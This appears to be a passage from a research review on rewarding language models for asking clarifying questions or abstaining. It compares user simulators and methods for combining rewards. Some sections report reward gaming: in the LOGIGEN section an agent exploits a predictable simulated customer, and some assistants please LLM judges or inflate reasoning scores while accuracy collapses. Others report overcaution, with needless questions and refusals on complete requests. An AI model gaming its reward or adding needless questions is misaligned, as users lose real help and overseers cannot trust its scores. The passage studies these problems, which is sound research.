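Suh and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested their assistants with people. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen 2.5 3B that differed only in the simulator used in training. Two language models, given the user's hidden goal, rated each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average rating was the reward. Every simulator in the main comparison was built on Qwen 2.5 14B, so the fine-tuned one had no advantage in size.

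In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side, and the participant chose the better reply to continue from. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against the starting model | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
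| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting model | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

People therefore detected no benefit from training with a role-playing user. They often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. The assistant trained with the role-playing user seemed thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

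The study included only the simplest role-player, with no persona and no real opening message. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. Because both assistants always replied to the same conversation, the study doesn't show how either would have performed over a whole conversation of its own.

A wider comparison used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist. The assistant reads the conversation so far and writes one more reply. Three language models that were not used in training judged which checklist items the reply met.

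| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1 | – |
| Role-play, Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-play after a real first message, Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-play with personas, Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Role-play with personas, Qwen3 14B | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Role-play with personas, Qwen3 32B | 59.2 | 63.3 |
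| Fine-tuned, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen 2.5 14B | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.8 | 75.0 |

Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-player, judging by these scores. WildBench's requests and the fine-tuned simulators' training data both come from WildChat. This shared source may have helped the fine-tuned simulators, even though the conversations were different.

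Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger model makes a better training partner only if it is fine-tuned, but this may be slightly too strong. The assistant trained with the 32B role-player beat the one trained with the Qwen3 14B role-player in 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points). Among the fine-tuned simulators, moving from 7B to 14B made no clear difference, but moving to 32B helped.

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. When the assistant was trained with the 14B fine-tuned simulator rather than plain role-play, the share of checklist items it met was 12.9 percentage points higher for creative writing and 10.2 points higher for editing. The differences for maths and coding weren't significant. Compared with the starting model, the assistant improved most in cultural sensitivity, detail and clarity, while its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code didn't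 change significantly.

So the training doesn't seem to have damaged the model's ability to solve problems. But the comparison of numerical accuracy and code correctness includes only the starting model and two assistants trained with simulated users, so it can't show whether answer-only training would have raised either measure. The gains are also weak evidence about deference, because an assistant can be clear and detailed while guessing what the user meant.

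A final test paired the trained assistants with different simulators. The scores are average rewards, rescaled to 0–100.

| User in the test | Starting model | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations from another period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

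When tested with a role-playing user, the assistant trained on role-play did as well as any other. With a fine-tuned user, it scored about ten points below the assistant trained with that kind of user, but still 12 points above the starting model. People in the writing study, however, had no preference between this assistant and the starting model. The different tasks may explain some of the mismatch, but the assistant may also have learned to please the judges in ways that people don't care about. If so, a more realistic simulator wouldn't fix the problem, because the reward would still overrate such replies.

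### Exploiting a predictable user

Removing the judge doesn't solve the problem either. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a reward based on whether the company's database ended up in the right state, so sounding helpful did not raise the reward. They still found signs of what they call user-simulator hacking.

One agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at a temperature of 0.1, and another trained with the same simulator at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so at 0.1 the customer responds to the same message in nearly the same way each time. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner.

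When GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, the agent trained at 0.1 improved on retail tasks until about step 600 to 700, then its score fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. The 0.1 agent's score did not decline when DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, was the customer, so testing only with that simulator would have hidden the problem.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found phrases that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from the simulator. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had seen too few ways of phrasing a request. Either problem would make it harder to learn to ask good questions. For example, if "Please confirm the details" always made the simulated customer list every hidden fact, the agent would have no reason to work out which fact it needed.

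### Users who leave things out

If simulated users are too forthcoming, making them less so seems an obvious remedy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested this by randomly replacing sentences in a cooperative simulator's replies with the marker "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them. Each sentence had a fixed chance of being replaced. The simulator didn't know which sentences were missing, but would repeat them if asked. The agents worked on retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on the booking tasks in ToolWOZ.

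The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on Qwen3.5 4B completed, first when they received everything the user said and then when each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost.

| Training | τ²-bench: all heard | τ²-bench: 40% lost | ToolWOZ: all heard | ToolWOZ: 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| GRPO, all heard | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, 40% lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
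| STAGPO, 40% lost | 51.0 | 42.7 | 87.1 | 81.5 |

Training with standard GRPO on incomplete user replies didn't make the agents better at handling them. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or gradually removing more from the replies, didn't help beyond the variation between runs either.

Asking more often did not help much either. On ToolWOZ, a prompt that warned the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after text was lost, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then took 150 conversations in which an important detail seemed to be missing and replayed them from that point. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11 points. Asking the user to repeat it once, at the right moment, recovered 41% of that gain (25% in the 105 cases that the researchers confirmed on checking). Asking whenever anything was missing recovered only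 12%. The agents evidently had trouble telling which missing detail mattered.

GRPO probably failed because of the credit problem described in the section on useful questions. Suppose the travel date gets lost in four of eight rollouts, and those four fail. Their low advantages then reflect bad luck more than the agent's actions, and GRPO penalizes a sensible question in one of those rollouts as much as every other turn in it.

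The method in the last row, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), addresses this. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Training then compares turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation. If two agents lack the date and only the one that asks for it completes the booking, training credits the success to the turn where it asked.

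STAGPO also starts with a short supervised stage, so comparing the table's rows only partly separates the effect of that stage from the effect of the algorithm. When both methods had that stage, a 2B model on ToolWOZ completed 76.8% of tasks with incomplete replies if trained with STAGPO and 62.5% if trained with GRPO. A 4B agent trained with STAGPO on complete replies alone still completed 80.8% when 40% of sentences were lost. Better credit assignment therefore seems to have mattered more than practice with difficult users. On τ²-bench, though, STAGPO's advantage with the 4B model was small.

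The marker made this test easier than real life because it shows exactly where something is missing, while a person who forgets to mention a date leaves no sign of the gap. Bao and colleagues didn't test users who refuse to answer, as MIMESIS sometimes does. If a simulator refuses too often, a policy may learn to stop asking because each question wastes a turn.

### Choosing and testing a simulator

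Varying the simulated users is the easiest protection against exploitation. Raising the temperature requires nothing extra, and Zeng and colleagues also suggest using several models as users, along with personas and interruptions. But variety doesn't necessarily make simulated users more like real ones. In the Berkeley experiment, the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real opening messages, which is no better than chance.

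There is stronger evidence for fine-tuning simulators on human data than for prompting them to role-play. Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained with each kind of simulator, and people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Role-play can still be useful, since CollabLLM was trained with a prompted simulator and also increased user satisfaction. Fine-tuning data must also suit the behavior being trained. The Berkeley simulator was trained on messages that WildChat users sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those models seldom asked clarifying questions, the data contain few examples of how people answer them, and the simulator's replies will become less reliable as the assistant learns to ask more. Suh and colleagues propose retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. Gul and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned simulator might repeat private information from real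 conversations.

Testing a trained assistant with an unfamiliar simulator is a useful check if the new simulator is a different kind of user. Tests with only role-playing users would have shown almost no difference between the assistant trained with personas and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The gap was at most about one point with each role-playing user, but 2.2 points with the fine-tuned simulator and 6.0 with a simulator fine-tuned on data from another period.

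Tests with people can reveal problems that simulation hides, such as the high-effort questions that Sun and colleagues' agent asked real programmers. But the results depend on what the researchers measure. The Berkeley participants chose the reply they preferred, and people may prefer a confident guess until they discover it was wrong. A user study of deference would need to count both unnecessary questions and wrong guesses.

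## Combining these rewards with training on checkable answers

A developer who wants a model to both solve problems and ask good questions has to combine a deference reward with training on checkable answers. There are four main ways to do this.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the tasks, so that complete problems earn the answer reward and incomplete ones a deference reward | The answer reward on complete problems | Needless questions and refusals on complete problems, because the same weights handle both kinds |
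| Add the rewards, so that every response can earn both | Both goals on every prompt | A high score for one goal can make up for failure at the other |
| Train in stages | A clear goal at each stage | A later stage can erase what an earlier one taught |
| Leave the questions to a separate model | The solver's weights, and so its skill on complete problems | Extra running costs, and needless questions if nothing decides when to ask |

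ACA-RL mixes tasks in training, and incomplete problems make up 30% of the data. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so a clarifying question about one problem is never scored against a correct answer to another. CLARITI is instead a separate model, and the coding agent that repairs the software stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues similarly handled abstention with a separate classifier that withholds low-confidence answers. But a solver trained only on answers may still guess when missing information becomes apparent partway through its work.

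### Two responses with the same sum

Adding two rewards together can remove the training signal even when both rewards are accurate. Suppose a response to the parent who asked about paracetamol can earn 1 point for giving the correct dose and 1 point for asking the child's weight. A response that guesses the correct dose without asking scores (1, 0), and one that asks but then gives the wrong dose scores (0, 1). Both sums are 1, so if these are the only two rollouts in a group, both advantages are 0.

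Adding a response that asks a good question and answers correctly, and one that does neither, gives sums of 1, 1, 2 and 0. The last two get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, but the lucky guess and the good question both still get 0, even though one model needs to learn to ask and the other needs to learn to calculate. Weighting the two rewards differently would give these responses different advantages, but the developer then has to decide which failure is worse.

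Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a broader loss of information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better rollout the same advantage whether it beats the other by one point or by two. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

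Here r_{k,i} is rollout i's score on reward k, and w_k is that reward's weight. GDPO then normalizes the results across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this normalization, a lead of two points gets twice the advantage of a lead of one.

But GDPO doesn't solve the parent's problem. In the group of two, each response gets a positive and a negative advantage of equal size, which cancel. In larger groups GDPO can break the tie, but it does so according to how common each success is. If a share m of the rollouts earns a yes-or-no reward, the gap in advantage between earning it and missing it is 1/√(m(1 − m)). The gap is smallest when half the rollouts succeed and grows as success becomes rarer or more common.

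The table works through an invented group of eight, with equal weights and without GDPO's batch step.

| Response | Number | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 6 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| Good question, wrong dose | 1 | +0.38 | +0.91 |
| Wrong guess | 1 | −2.65 | −2.11 |

GDPO reinforces the question more strongly because only one response in eight asked. This would help a model that rarely asks. But if half the responses had asked and only one had found the correct dose, GDPO would favour a correct guess over a question followed by a wrong dose. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls separate normalization implicit reward weighting, which does not resolve conflicts between rewards.

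*GD²PO* (2026) tries to remove those conflicts by discarding rollouts whose rewards strongly conflict and giving less weight to prompts where such rollouts dominate. For deference, this could discard the most informative cases, since the rewards conflict on both the lucky guess and the good question with a wrong dose.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on rewards for accuracy, format, length and working code, none of which concern asking or abstaining. In a tool-use task, a 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It used the right format in 80.7% of responses with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These gains are modest, and GRPO was trained on the same rewards, only combined differently. The comparison has no answer-only baseline, so it doesn't show whether adding the format reward reduced accuracy.

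### Conditions and minimum requirements

A model may learn the easier of two rewards first, even at the expense of the harder one. When Liu and colleagues rewarded maths models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5B model earned the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered under GDPO. With a 7B model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Asking a question is probably also much easier to learn than solving the problem, so the reward for asking might dominate early training even if its weight is small.

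Applying the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. The table shows the percentage results for the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 problems.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
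| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only the last version was more accurate than the untrained model. The condition raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points but changed it little on the other four benchmarks (−0.4 to +1.9 points). It also allowed more long responses. Here too, an answer-only run might have done better than any of these.

For deference, it matters which reward depends on the other. The next table applies three rules to the parent's request.

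| Rule | Correct guess | Question, wrong dose | Question, correct dose | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward the question only if the dose is correct | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward the dose only if the model asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The rule in the second row protects accuracy and stops a model from being rewarded for asking questions and then ignoring the replies. But it gives a useful question followed by an arithmetic mistake the same score as a blind guess. This credit problem underlies information self-locking, where a model's poor use of replies prevents it from learning to ask.

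The rule in the last row gives no reward to a response that doesn't ask, even if it guesses correctly, much as Yu and colleagues' rewards for image questions fall to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion. Like the rubric criterion for asking, this rule must apply only when the parent hasn't stated the weight, so the developer needs reliable labels for which requests are incomplete.

A condition can also be gradual. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, designate one reward as primary and the other as auxiliary, and normalize them separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, their method adds them. If they conflict, the combined advantage is

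$$A = A_{\text{primary}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{auxiliary}}|}{|A_{\text{primary}}|}\right)\right]$$

where α sets the strength of the auxiliary reward (a small constant in the published formula prevents division by zero). The factor in square brackets is always above 0, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse it. A final normalization may shift all the advantages up or down, but it keeps their order.

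With correctness as the primary reward and α = 1, the values before that final step in the invented group of eight are +0.25 for each correct guess, −0.16 for the good question with a wrong dose, and −2.11 for the wrong guess. The method still distinguishes the two wrong responses, which a strict condition on correctness would not do. Yuan and colleagues report the best results on the primary objective across several domains and models, using pairs of objectives such as correctness and brevity.

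Ranking correctness first works well for complete requests. When a request is incomplete, it places every lucky guess above a good question that led to a wrong answer. Across many groups, asking can still score higher than guessing if the replies make correct answers more common, but only if training lets the conversation continue after the question.

None of these rules corrects a faulty reward. Yang and colleagues point out in their Rubric Dropout paper that GDPO improves the resolution of the training signal and isn't aimed at reward hacking. If a judge accepts "Any other details?" as a request for the child's weight, GDPO will normalize that false credit the same way it normalizes correct credit.

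### Answer keys and rubrics on the same model

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the Chen group that wrote the rubric survey) tested a mixture of tasks in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, Dr. SCI, contains science questions with checkable answers and open-ended ones with rubrics. For open-ended questions, the reward is a weighted average of the rubric criteria and a check of the final answer.

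They trained copies of the same 4B model and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on open-ended versions of those questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Checkable answers only | 100,000 | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Rubrics without a separate answer check | 100,000 | 48.7 | 18.7 |
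| Rubrics with an answer check | 100,000 | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Both kinds of question | 153,000 | 54.2 | 24.9 |

The mixture beat training on checkable answers alone by 1.8 points on multiple choice and 4.1 on open-ended questions. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues cites this as evidence that mixed rewards outperform either kind alone. But the mixed run also had 53% more training questions, which may explain some or all of its lead. A fair test would give both runs 100,000 questions.

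The benefit of the answer check seems clearer, since adding it to rubric rewards improved both scores with the same number of questions. Chen and colleagues give the answer a dominant weight and say that the check prevents rubric points from compensating for a wrong answer. In a weighted average, that is guaranteed only if the answer's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the other criteria, but a dominant weight should at least make such compensation uncommon.

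A second study, *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), applies both rewards to the same maths problems, which avoids the difference in data. (Yuan and colleagues gave their unrelated method the same name.) It checks answers against an answer key and uses a judge to score the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. The answer advantage compares all the responses in a group, while the reasoning advantage compares only the correct ones, so a wrong answer gets nothing for its reasoning. *PAPO* then adds the two advantages.

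The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Reward | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.3 |
| Reasoning only | 44.0, later falling to 2.4 |
| Answer score multiplied by reasoning score | 46.7 |
| Separate advantages, reasoning compared across all responses | 49.6 |
| Separate advantages, reasoning compared across correct responses | 51.3 |

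With the reasoning reward alone, responses grew longer and the judge's score climbed to its maximum while accuracy collapsed. The full method scored 5 points higher than the answer-only baseline and beat it in 28 of 30 comparisons across five model configurations and six benchmarks. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random ones, the model did worse than with the answer reward alone, so the gain depended on real information about the reasoning.

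They partly blame the failure of multiplication on groups in which every answer is correct, but both methods produce the same advantages in these groups, because every answer score is 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The methods differ in groups with both correct and wrong answers, where separate normalization gives more weight to differences in reasoning.

The same rule could distinguish lucky guesses from good questions. Suppose four of eight responses to the parent are correct, and two of those four asked for the weight. The two that asked get an advantage of +2, the two lucky guesses get 0 without any separate penalty for guessing, and the four wrong responses get −1. But a response that asks a good question and then gives a wrong dose gets the same −1 as a wrong guess. Tan and colleagues trained only on single-turn maths and say they have not validated the method on multi-turn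 interaction.

The rubric survey describes two related designs. LongTraceRL gives rubric credit only to correct responses, and StitchCUDA pairs a rubric with a test that runs the code, so code that merely looks good gets no net reward. Like Dr. SCI and Tan and colleagues' method, both use rubrics to improve solutions. Sound reasoning tends to produce correct answers, so it is unsurprising that rewards for meeting a rubric and rewards for correctness help each other. But a question or an "I don't know" can replace an answer, so the gains in these studies are weak evidence that rewarding deference would do as little harm to accuracy.

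### Training order and durability

Answer-only training late in the process appears to weaken deference. Tülu 3 models abstained less after the verifiable-reward stage. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, answer-only training helped Qwen3-8B solve many more complete problems but made it worse at handling incomplete ones, which a count of solved problems would not have shown.

Putting answer-only training first has a different risk. It can leave no abstentions for a later stage to reinforce, as happened in *KARL* when the first stage used only binary rewards. This result and those from Bottman and Oblomkov's similar schedule favour building accuracy early while keeping some practice at deference in every stage.

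These experiments don't show how long a model that has learned to ask reliably would keep asking under answer-only training. None of them tracked a model's questions through such training after a reward had taught it to ask reliably. Tong and colleagues' starting model handled incomplete problems poorly, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints had no special training in asking.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that a model will keep the habit of asking clarifying questions longer if it asks only when information is missing. Answer-only training penalizes a question only if the model asks it during training and another response in the group is correct. This will constantly penalize a model that asks about everything, but rarely one that asks selectively, provided all the later training problems are complete. The selective habit could still fade through changes to the shared weights. To test this, a developer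 could train both kinds of model on answers only and measure, at regular checkpoints, how often each asks clarifying questions on incomplete problems.

Most of the evidence suggests that deference training does not damage other skills. ACA-RL matched its answer-only baseline on a broad test, and KARL's training on factual questions barely changed Llama's reasoning scores. The larger risk is that the model will use the new behaviour where it isn't needed. CollabLLM, for example, learned to ask questions while coding and then asked needless ones about short stories. That change would not show up on a benchmark that forces the model to answer.

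### What developers have disclosed

A developer's account of its training method doesn't show how that method changed the model's behaviour. For example, DeepSeek disclosed the rewards for R1-Zero, but Huang and colleagues measured how often a different model, DeepSeek-R1, asks for missing information. Their result therefore can't be attributed to the rewards used for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek has also published work on rubrics. According to the rubric survey, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) uses them to assess mathematical reasoning and the feedback from the model that checks it, and Tan and colleagues adapted its grading standard for their judge. This work concerns the quality of proofs and does not directly address whether a model asks or abstains.

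Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO for another of its models, V3.2. When they tested that change in their tool-use task with the 1.5B Qwen model, accuracy was 29.3%, about a point lower than with standard GRPO, and no response had the correct format. The result shows that the change can fail with two rewards, but it is weak evidence about V3.2 itself, which DeepSeek trained on other tasks and with other rewards.

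Tülu 3's checkpoints allow a much stronger inference because outside researchers could measure each stage's effect without relying on the developer's evaluation. But each stage changes the training data as well as the reward. To isolate the effect of a deference reward, a developer would also have to release a model trained on the same data without that reward.
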